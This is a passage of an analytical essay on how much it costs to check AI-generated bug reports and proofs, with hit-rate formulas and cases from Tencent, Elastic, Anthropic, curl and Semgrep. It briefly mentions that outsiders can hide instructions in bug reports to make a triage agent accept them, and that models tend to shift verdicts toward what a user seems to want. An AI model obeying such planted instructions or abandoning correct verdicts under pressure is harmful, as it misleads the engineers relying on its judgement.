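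OpenAI said in its announcement that frontier models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts, but that figure counts only the AI's time. Even if the expert accepted every draft, she would be at most 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing a draft takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task. Lijo also questions the assumption that she has to redo a rejected draft from scratch. If some rejected drafts need only small repairs, the true speedup from trying the AI once is between 1.12 and 3.6 times.

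The formula assumes that she never accepts a bad draft. If she accepted one bad draft in ten, she would spend less time redoing work and would seem 1.20 times as fast instead of 1.12, but about one draft in sixteen would be bad work she had accepted.

### Asking for another attempt

The figure of 1.39 also assumes that each new draft has the same chance of being good. In practice, an AI that has just failed is probably facing a hard task. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when an AI keeps trying until a fallible checker accepts its answer. In their experiments, models from 2024 and earlier wrote solutions to short programming problems until one passed basic tests. More thorough tests then showed whether the accepted solution was correct.

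Their theoretical model explains why extra attempts can do harm. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they classed 58% of the problems as easy and the rest as hard. Llama solved easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests passed every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the chances at each attempt if all earlier attempts have failed the tests.

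| Attempt | Correct solution passes | Wrong solution passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 15% | 21% |

The tests are as good at the third attempt as at the first, but by then the problem is almost certainly hard, so a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does more than about five times as much, it is better not to ask at all. A solution that passes on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being right, but if a wrong one does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even rate is 10/11, or 91%.

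At that ratio of ten to one, the best number of attempts in the theoretical model was zero for almost all the AI models Stroebl and colleagues examined. Their actual runs covered ratios up to eight. At a ratio of four, the best number was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. It was often much higher when mistakes did little harm, especially for the Code Llama models, whose later solutions got worse more slowly. A current model that solves most problems at the first attempt would also have better odds from the start.

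The engineer faces a milder version of the problem when she asks the AI for more findings. The additional findings are likely to be worse than the first ones, but she checks each one before acting on it.

### More attempts or more judges

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the limit of this approach. Suppose the AI makes N attempts at a problem and a checker accepts some of them. The system then submits one of the accepted answers at random. If A is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt and P is the share of accepted attempts that are correct,

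$$\text{chance of submitting a correct answer} = P \times \left[1 - (1-A)^N\right]$$

With more attempts, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches P, which is a hit rate. Suppose an AI is right 20% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The chance of submitting a correct answer is 18% with one attempt, 54% with five and 69% with twenty. More attempts can't raise it above 69%, even though the AI almost always produces at least one correct answer in twenty attempts.

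Using more judges may not help either. Iyengar used the recorded verdicts of eight AI judges to compare a single judgment with a majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single judgment, and 95.5% of right answers, compared with 93.1%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake.

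On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, that raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points. A second opinion is worth getting if it raises the likelihood ratio, which requires the reviewers to make different mistakes. Two engineers who learned the same habits from the same colleague may add little to each other's checks.

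A checker can also be too strict when there is only one attempt. For AI agents fixing real software problems, discarding patches that an AI judge rated below 50% cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and there was nothing to replace them. A strict filter became worthwhile when the agents had more attempts.

Iyengar recommends measuring error rates on a small sample with known answers before dividing a budget between attempts and checks. In tests on public data, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The sample has to resemble the later work. The formula also assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, an assumption that fails if the answers are nearly identical.

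The sample also needs renewing when the AI changes, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. Wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the basic programming tests 1.5% of the time, while those from the much stronger GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues still found that accepted solutions from weaker models are more often wrong. A strong model writes so few wrong solutions that most of its accepted solutions are right.

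If people have the same difficulty, a better AI could leave more errors in the finished work. In Lijo's example, suppose a new model halves the share of drafts with an error from 10% to 5%, but its errors take twice as long to find. The best checking time falls slightly, from 12.3 to 10.8 minutes, and the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking doubles to 1.7%.

### When real findings run out

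*NOVA*, the theoretical paper on discovery through AI, analyses a system that keeps generating candidates and storing those that a checker accepts. Let M be the chance that a candidate is a real discovery nobody has made yet, and U the chance that it is false. The checker accepts a share r of the new real ones and a share δ of the false ones. The share of new entries that are false is then roughly

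$$\frac{\delta U}{rM + \delta U}$$

As the system uses up the easy discoveries, M falls. If δ and U stay the same, false entries eventually outnumber real ones. The paper calls this the contamination trap.

The same thing happens if the engineer asks for a second list. With the error rates above, she uses the first list to find and fix 6.4 of the ten flaws, and 28% of the findings she accepts are false. A second AI with the same recall and false alarm rate then searches for the remaining 3.6 flaws and gives her about 3 real findings and 50 false ones. If she judges them as well as before, she accepts 2.3 real findings and 2.5 false ones, so 52% of those she accepts are false. To keep that share at 28%, she would have to accept only 1.8% of the false findings instead of 5%.

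The formula assumes that candidates and verdicts are independent and that the same new discovery rarely comes up twice in one batch. It also takes the checker's error rates as given, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that as real findings become rare, people become less likely to accept any candidate, real or false. That would slow the contamination but make checkers miss more real findings.

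Those misses matter less if the search continues. In *NOVA*'s model, a checker who rejects a real discovery only slows progress, because the system may generate it again. A false discovery that the checker accepts stays in the store, and the AI may learn from it and produce more like it. If an engineer runs the AI once and moves on, a flaw she wrongly dismisses stays in the program.

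## Filtering findings before a person sees them

An engineer who judges every finding correctly still spends half an hour on each of the about 50 false ones on her list. She could run a quicker check over the list first and read only the findings that pass. People who handle bug reports call this triage, which covers sorting, filtering and ranking findings before anyone checks them in full.

A filter acts as a second test on whatever the AI has already reported. Like the AI, it makes two kinds of mistake, because it discards some real findings and lets some false ones through. Let p be the hit rate of the original list. Let s now stand for the share of real findings that the filter keeps, and f for the share of false findings that it keeps. Then

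$$\text{hit rate after filtering} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a reported finding is real by s/f, its likelihood ratio. A filter that keeps 90% of real findings (s) and 20% of false ones (f) has a ratio of 4.5. The table shows how this filter changes the engineer's list and the list from the program with a base rate of only 0.1%.

| Base rate | List | Real | False | Hit rate | Hours of checking | Net gain |
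|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Unfiltered | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | 41 | $3,925 |
| 1% | Filtered | 7.2 | 9.9 | 42% | 19 | $5,265 |
| 0.1% | Unfiltered | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% | 27 | −$1,860 |
| 0.1% | Filtered | 0.72 | 10 | 6.7% | 6 | $77 |

The filter nearly doubles the number of flaws the engineer confirms per hour in the first program. In the second, it raises the hit rate back above her break-even rate of 5.9%.

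These figures hold only if the filter is free and the findings it passes take no longer to check than before. The second assumption is optimistic, because the false findings that get past a filter are probably the most plausible ones. If each of these took an hour to dismiss, the engineer would still gain $4,770 on the first list but lose about $420 on the second.

### When a filter pays for itself

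A filter saves the cost of dismissing the false findings it removes and loses the value of the real ones. As before, let G be the net gain from checking a real finding ($800) and L the cost of checking a false one ($50). If the filter costs k per finding, it is better than checking everything when

$$(1-p)(1-f)L > p(1-s)G + k$$

On the first list, the filter removes 39.6 false findings, which saves $1,980, and 0.8 real ones, which loses $640. It also frees 21 hours of the engineer's time. If she finds one flaw every 20 hours by reading code unaided, she can find about one more in that time, which more than replaces the 0.8 lost.

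Leaving out k, the condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{1-f}{1-s} \times \frac{L}{G} = \frac{0.8}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{16} = \frac{1}{2}$$

So this filter helps only if fewer than one in three findings were real before filtering. On a better list, she should check everything. Filtering also can't make a very bad list worth checking, because the original hit rate has to be at least 1.4% for the filtered hit rate to reach 5.9%.

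Because of the upper limit, a second filter can reduce the gain from checking even if it is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. It would raise the hit rate on the engineer's list from 42% to 77% but lower her gain by $180. The filter would discard a tenth of the real findings, and at a 42% hit rate, that loss is greater than the saving from having fewer findings to check.

### A second model's judgement

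The easiest filter to set up is another AI model that reads each finding and classifies it as real or false. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. Tencent's own static analysis tool scans every code change, and a developer examines each alarm. If the developer thinks an alarm is false, a second reviewer examines it too. Each round takes about ten minutes, according to interviews with five employees.

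The researchers collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, covering three common types of error, such as division by zero. Reviewers had already found 105 of them to be real, a hit rate of 24%. This is higher than the hit rate in everyday use, which was below 10%, because the researchers had to leave out many false alarms whose code was incomplete or unavailable.

They gave the alarms to four models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1), ran each query three times and took the majority answer. They tried six methods, and each range below covers the four models.

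| Method | Hit rate after filtering | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 26–29% | 62–84% | 26–52% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 28–29% | 76–94% | 24–40% |
| Worked examples | 26–46% | 59–83% | 43–72% |
| Description of the bug type | 27–41% | 54–87% | 52–65% |
| LLM4SA | 63–85% | 65–86% | 84–96% |
| LLM4PFA | 83–93% | 75–88% | 94–98% |

Asking the models outright barely helped, raising the hit rate by five percentage points at most. The last two methods combine a model with static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model the warning and hundreds of lines of surrounding code. LLM4PFA finds the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the faulty line, and the model judges whether they can all hold at once.

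Depending on the method and model, checking an alarm took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds and cost between $0.0011 and $0.12, compared with 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The main drawback of such a filter is that it discards some real bugs. With Claude, LLM4PFA kept 88% of the real bugs and 6% of the false alarms. At those rates, filtering the 433 alarms would cut the reviewers' work from about 127 hours to 22 but discard about 13 real bugs, so Tencent would save roughly eight hours for each bug it missed. That seems worthwhile if the bug is minor, but not if it would stop the advertising system for an afternoon. If the filter did equally well on the full stream of alarms, where more than 90% are false, it would save at least 24 hours per missed bug.

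Tencent expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and neither of the two best methods did so with any model. Du and colleagues therefore suggest using such a filter to replace only one round of human review. If it replaced the second round, a real bug would be missed only when both the developer and the model dismissed it.

A filter with a higher hit rate can be the wrong choice if it discards too many real vulnerabilities. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-ons for AI agents, compared filters on 848 suspected vulnerabilities. A simple rule that removed findings matching two harmless coding patterns kept 99.7% of the real vulnerabilities and had a hit rate of 41.9%. A language model that saw a few lines around the suspect code had a hit rate of 60.0% but kept only 90.5% of the real ones. A model that saw the whole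 function had a hit rate of 66.5% but kept only 63.5% of them.

For the engineer, losing one real finding cancels out the saving from discarding sixteen false ones. For each extra real finding lost, replacing the simple rule with the first model would discard only about eight more false ones, and replacing the first model with the second would discard about one more. The simple rule is therefore the best of the three for her. The researchers still reviewed every case by hand because they didn't think any automatic method was precise enough to replace manual review.

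A filter can also keep most real findings overall but dismiss many of a particular type. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 on a standard set of deliberately vulnerable programs. The agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. For several types of injection attack, in which an outsider's input runs as a command or database query, it dismissed fewer than 3%. The errors were concentrated in weaknesses that are harder to see by following data through the code. The agent sometimes treated these as advice on good practice and sometimes inferred protections that didn't exist. A team that knew this could use the agent to filter injection findings and send the other categories straight to a person.

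### Mistakes that both models make

A second model helps only if it catches the first model's mistakes. Suppose half of the false findings on the engineer's list come from one error, such as overlooking a safety check elsewhere in the program, and the filter model makes the same error. It keeps 90% of those findings, the same share as for real ones, and 20% of the other false findings.

The filtered list then has about 27 false findings instead of 10, and its hit rate is 21% instead of 42%. The filter adds about $470 to the engineer's gain, compared with $1,340 if the two models made unrelated mistakes. In the program with a base rate of 0.1%, the hit rate after filtering would be 2.6%, and she would lose money by checking the list. Testing the filter on a general collection of bad bug reports wouldn't reveal the problem, so she has to measure f on false findings from the AI she uses.

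Such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models' mistakes coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three equally likely wrong answers, unrelated mistakes would match a third of the time.

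Changing the type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and using the two types in sequence helped little.

Arguing with a model doesn't provide an independent opinion either. Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes how one software maintainer handles 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI. He works with an AI agent and challenges whatever it concludes until it produces a long rebuttal of the report or convinces him that the flaw is real. He does this because he has accepted too many false reports. But language models tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to want, so an agent may abandon a correct verdict under pressure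 as readily as a wrong one.

### Running the code

Running the program avoids shared misreadings, because a crash doesn't depend on how a model reads the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models look for memory errors by running the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real.

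If a test never passes a false finding, f is zero and the hit rate is 100% at any base rate. The test's value then depends on how many real findings it passes. For the engineer's list, it is better than checking everything if it passes more than 61% of the real findings. It is better than the filter that passes 90% of real findings and 20% of false ones if it passes more than 82% of the real findings. At the lower base rate, a test that passed half of the real findings would earn her $320, four times as much as that filter.

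If the test keeps 60% of the real findings, about 6% of the findings it rejects are still real. That is just above her break-even rate, so she should check those too, after the ones that passed.

Many flaws don't cause a crash. A program that lets the wrong person read a file may run perfectly, and a test can detect the problem only if someone has specified who should have access. A bug that does cause a crash may also not matter much. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old error that could crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. Anthropic therefore has another copy of the model read each report and judge whether it is "real and interesting".

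### Ranking by value per minute

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision about each finding. Ranking keeps them all and puts the best ones first, which suits an engineer who doesn't have time for the whole list. She should rank them by expected value per minute of checking:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{chance that the finding is real} \times \text{value if real}}{\text{expected minutes to check}}$$

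| Finding | Chance it is real | Value if real | Time to check | Expected value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $500 | 2 hours | $2.50 |
| B | 10% | $10,000 | 8 hours | $2.08 |
| C | 20% | $1,000 | 15 minutes | $13.33 |

C should come first because it takes so little time to check, perhaps thanks to a script in the report that triggers the failure. Sorting by confidence would put A first, and sorting by expected value would put B first. The engineer's time costs $1.67 a minute, so all three are worth checking if she has ten and a quarter hours. If she has only two and a quarter hours, she should check C and A.

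The same idea can save computing time before there are any findings to rank. Anthropic's researchers have the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and start with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet might get a 5.

### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic, a search software company, uses all of these methods on reports from its bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the scheme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. For a typical report, a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes, while the agent costs about $2.

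HackerOne, the platform that runs the scheme, first screens the reports with its own AI. Claude then assesses each remaining report in eight steps. The most important step is working out who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has the same access legitimately. A second run of Claude assesses the report before it is given the first assessment, and if the two differ seriously, the report goes to an engineer. The agent rejects about 70% of reports at this stage. For some of the others, it sets up Elastic's software on a temporary machine and follows the steps in the report.

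This reproduction step confirms the finding about half the time. When it doesn't, the person who sent the report has often tested an old version, or the software is working as intended. For example, Elastic's products make web requests by design, which outsiders often mistake for a vulnerability.

Elastic's engineers improved the agent by comparing its recommendations with past decisions. The most useful change was to give it the historical acceptance rate for each category of report, which in effect supplied the prior odds. These rates range from single digits to above 50%. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of corrections raised the agent's hit rate from 52% to 68% and its agreement with engineers from 75% to 84%. On 764 past reports, agreement was 85%.

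Like accuracy, agreement is a weak measure when most reports are bad, and Elastic doesn't give the agent's recall. If the agent accepted 30% of the 300 reports, roughly its usual rate, the other figures imply that it rejected about a quarter of the valid ones. The 764 reports also seem to come from the same 3,300 or so past reports that the engineers used to write the agent's rules, which would inflate the result. Elastic acknowledges that the agent's performance on new reports is what matters.

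At $2 per finding, filtering the engineer's list would cost $115, a small part of the $1,340 it adds to her gain. At the 0.1% base rate, filtering would cost about $100, more than the $77 she stood to make.

At Elastic, an engineer still makes the final decision on every report, so the agent helps mainly by making each check shorter. Du and colleagues report that written explanations from a model cut the time for a review at Tencent from about ten minutes to three, though they don't describe an experiment behind that figure. If explanations saved the engineer in the example the same proportion of her time, she would check her whole list in about 12 hours and gain almost $6,800. That is more than she would gain with the filter, and she wouldn't lose any real findings.

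Filtering by an agent works only if the engineer who reads its analysis still thinks for herself. Elastic found that early versions of its agent accepted a report's account without checking it in more than 30% of analyses, and it believes people are prone to the same mistake. A confident explanation from the agent could mislead an engineer in the same way. Outsiders can also hide instructions in a report to make the agent accept it, so Elastic doesn't let the agent close reports or contact anyone.

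### Checking what the filter discards

Someone has to check discarded findings to learn how many real ones the filter is losing. In the study of agent add-ons, researchers examined 50 randomly chosen findings that one stage of their system had filtered out. None were real vulnerabilities, so the researchers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.8% of that stage's discards were real.

That is just under the engineer's break-even rate, so if she got the same result, she could conclude that her discards weren't worth checking. But about 2% of them are real, so a sample of 50 would include at least one real finding almost two times in three, and she would then need a larger sample. Even 50 checks take 25 hours at half an hour each, so she would probably have to spread them over several programs.

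### Anthropic's disclosure funnel

The reported hit rate also depends on which findings people review. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source software. The table compares the dashboard's counts for November 2 with those Anthropic (2026) gave on May 22.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
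| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed a small and unusual selection of the 23,019 candidates, so the 90.8% does not establish that Claude had found about 20,900 real vulnerabilities by May. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage.

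Anthropic prioritizes findings that Claude rates as high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, reports 6,202 such findings among 23,019 candidates. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them (28%), which made up about nine-tenths of all the findings reviewed. They had reviewed fewer than 1% of the other 16,817 candidates.

The unreviewed candidates could have a much lower hit rate than the reviewed ones. Claude may rate a flaw as severe partly because there is a working attack, which is also good evidence that the flaw is real. The review results alone show that between 7.5% and 99% of all candidates were real. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the overall hit rate would be 53%.

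The number of patches is no better a guide. Only 0.4% of the May candidates had a patch, but Lang (2026), writing for the security company ObjectSecurity, warns that this doesn't show the rest were noise. Most candidates hadn't reached a maintainer by then, and many of those that had were recent.

The 90.8% also depends on a broad definition of a real finding, which includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, but reviewers agreed that only 62.4% were that severe. The lower figure is the relevant hit rate for a maintainer who cares only about severe flaws.

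Maintainers' ratings are lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at published findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that outside experts gave the same severity rating as Claude for 89% of 198 findings. The two results may differ because of which findings were chosen or who rated them.

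Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts the reported hit rate because the public record listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. A withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, though, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known problem or when someone edits its details. He also points to curl, where one of five reported findings was a confirmed vulnerability, three were false and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to generalise from, and a low hit rate is unsurprising because curl's code has been unusually heavily scrutinised.

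The firms confirmed 95.7% of the 4,476 findings they reviewed between May and November. The models may have improved, or Anthropic may have become better at choosing what to send. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining candidates would help distinguish between these explanations. A sample of 200 would estimate their hit rate to within about seven percentage points and would add about 3% to the number of reviews the firms have already done.

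## Hit rates measured in software, mathematics and scientific papers

Outside reviewers have judged only about a sixth of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard. A test on curl was much smaller, but the maintainers judged every reported vulnerability. Someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code, and Daniel Stenberg received the results in May 2026. He describes the outcome in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

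Garrity cites this result, in which one of five findings was a real vulnerability. The scan had listed all five as "confirmed security vulnerabilities", and curl's security team needed several hours to reject four of them. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The real vulnerability was of low severity. At this 20% hit rate, checking the findings was worthwhile only if a real vulnerability was worth at least the effort of five checks.

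Stenberg doesn't say exactly how long the checking took. If three people spent four hours each at the engineer's $100 an hour, it cost $1,200, which is a lot to pay for one minor flaw. But the scan also reported about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false findings among them. If each fix was worth $60 more than it cost to make, together they covered the $1,200.

With so few findings, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes at curl in the previous eight to ten months, and the easy bugs were fixed first.

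By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. SecurityWeek (2026) credited six of the year's vulnerabilities to Aisle, a security company that uses its own AI platform. In the autumn, Stenberg (2026) announced a high-severity flaw in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, only curl's third of that severity since 2021. The scan's recall was probably low, although some of these flaws may be in code newer than the scan.

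### Forty-five more findings at curl

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, sent curl's maintainers 45 more findings. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. Following the advice in the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

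The hit rate was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for bugs of any kind. Suppose each finding took an hour to check at $100 an hour, for a total of $4,500 for all 45, and suppose a low-severity vulnerability is worth $500. The five vulnerabilities would be worth $2,500, so the other 36 bugs would have to be worth about $56 each to cover the remaining $2,000.

Stenberg doubts that many of the findings are worth much. They are mostly theoretical problems that no user has run into, and he says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

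Confirming a vulnerability also creates more work. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes this work, which includes writing a patch, finding out when the bug first appeared and publishing a detailed advisory. The value of a real finding, V, should be what remains after subtracting that work, and it may be zero for a very minor flaw.

curl has been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more of the far-fetched ones as ordinary bugs. This lowers the hit rate even if the AI's findings are as good as before. It doesn't explain everything, though. Earlier in the year about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of those from OSS Scanner.

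### Coding agents on eleven web applications

In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), researchers had two coding agents search eleven large open-source web applications for six kinds of vulnerability. They checked all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code reported 330, of which 46 (14%) were real, and Codex reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real.

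Claude Code and the engineer's list have almost exactly the same hit rate. Semgrep doesn't say how long the checking took, but at the engineer's costs the checking would come to about $23,400, or $509 for each real vulnerability. Running Claude Code on all eleven applications cost $114, about 0.5 per cent of the total.

The hit rate varied a lot by type of vulnerability. The last column of the table shows how much a real finding from Claude Code would have to be worth for the engineer to break even.

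| Kind of vulnerability | Claude Code: real findings | Codex: real findings | Break-even value, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing another user's records by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 | $377 |
| Planting a script in a page that others will open | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 | $458 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 | $510 |
| Making the server send requests for the attacker | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 | $556 |
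| Getting past access checks | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 | $633 |
| Slipping commands into a database query | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 | $1,100 |

If every flaw is worth $1,000, the engineer should check every Claude Code finding except those about database queries. But a flaw that exposes a whole database may be worth far more, and two real findings are too few to estimate the hit rate reliably.

The break-even value in the first row looks too low, because these findings were the hardest to judge. Many seemed correct when the researchers read the code, and they learned that these were false only by testing them on the running application. If dismissing a false finding takes two hours instead of half an hour, the break-even value rises from $377 to about $908.

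Even within one type of finding, the hit rate varied by application. All ten of Claude Code's findings about other users' records in one application were real, but none of the seven in another were. Three identical searches of one application also gave different results, with 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped.

Semgrep sells its own code-scanning software, so it has an interest in how well its rivals do. The two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current agents. The gap between a few dollars of computing and thousands of dollars of checking is less likely to have closed, because newer models don't reduce the hourly cost of a researcher.

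### The price of a finding

Companies often report the cost of producing AI findings without the cost of checking them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, examine one widely quoted example. Anthropic reported that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833.

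The single run that found a bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost even less, under $50. But Anthropic could not know in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed, so it had to pay for all of them.

None of these figures includes the work of confirming that a finding is real, removing duplicates or reviewing a patch. Pesoli and colleagues add the first two of these to the cost of generating the findings:

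$$\text{cost per real finding} = \frac{\text{cost of generating} + \text{cost of checking}}{\text{number of findings} \times \text{hit rate}}$$

Of the 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers, 22 were vulnerabilities, a hit rate of 19.6%. If each report takes between half an hour and two hours to check, and an expert's time costs $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability.

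The hours and wages are assumptions, and the top of the range is ten times the bottom, but the range still shows that checking can easily cost as much as the computing. A low hit rate also raises the computing cost of each real finding. If one in five of the Mythos findings had been a vulnerability, as with Firefox, the computing cost of $417 to $833 per finding would become about $2,100 to $4,250 per vulnerability, excluding the cost of checking.

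A browser vulnerability is probably worth more to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, than any of these amounts, particularly as 14 of the 22 were high severity. The prices brokers pay for attacks aren't a good guide to a vulnerability's value. One broker reportedly offered up to $3 million for a way into Chrome, but that price was for a reliable, secret attack, which may need several bugs and months of further work.

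### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of the hundreds of unsolved problems that Paul Erdős left when he died in 1996. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the database listed as open. After checking its own work, the system left 212 candidate solutions for people to examine, and they were able to grade 200.

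| Definition of a real finding | Number | Share of 200 | Candidates per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | 63 | 31.5% | 3 |
| It also answers the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 | 6.5% | 15 |
| It also seems to be new | 5 | 2.5% | 40 |

The other 137 proofs were wrong. Of the 63 correct ones, 50 proved something true that didn't settle the intended problem, often because the problem's wording allowed an easier interpretation. In another eight cases, the literature already contained a solution that the database had missed.

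Even the five solutions classed as new may not be new. A week after publishing the study, Feng and colleagues reclassified one solution from new to rediscovered. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces a proof from its training data without anyone recognising the source.

Searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant took longer than checking the logic. Feng and colleagues don't give a total in hours, but suppose a mathematician needs two hours to check each proof, and another ten hours for each correct one to find out whether it is new and answers the right question. Checking all 200 candidates would take 400 hours, and the further work on the 63 correct proofs would take 630. The total of 1,030 hours comes to 79 hours for each problem settled and 206 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, for each new solution.

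So most of the effort would go on correct proofs, and a model that made fewer logical mistakes wouldn't necessarily save much time. It could even add to the work if most of its additional correct proofs answered the wrong question.

A new solution to a famous problem would obviously be worth five weeks, but Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. A mathematician working unaided on one of them might have solved it in less time. The eight solutions from the literature are useful too, since they stop others from working on problems that are already solved.

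*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. Eight of the 13 came from the literature. Also, 13 out of 700 is the share of problems that the system settled. Someone deciding whether to read the next candidate needs the share of candidates that are good, which is 13 out of 200.

### Proofs that a computer can check

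Later projects have removed part of the human checking by having the AI write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites a search of this kind that resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%. This figure is a share of problems attempted, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2.5% of Gemini's candidates that seemed to be new. The failed attempts used computing time but didn't produce hundreds of flawed proofs for someone to read.

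A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests AI models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, partly because these are easier to translate correctly. A model can settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it. Most of the conjectures have probably had little attention from mathematicians, so success on them may be weak evidence of how models would do on harder problems.

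When a result has no formal proof, mathematicians have to check it, and few can. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test that used 30 human referees for 39 submissions.

Models have also improved since Feng and colleagues ran their system. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result that *FrontierMath Erdős* cites. A result that important could justify a very large number of failures. But nobody outside the company can work out the model's hit rate without knowing how many problems it tried.

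### Errors in scientific papers

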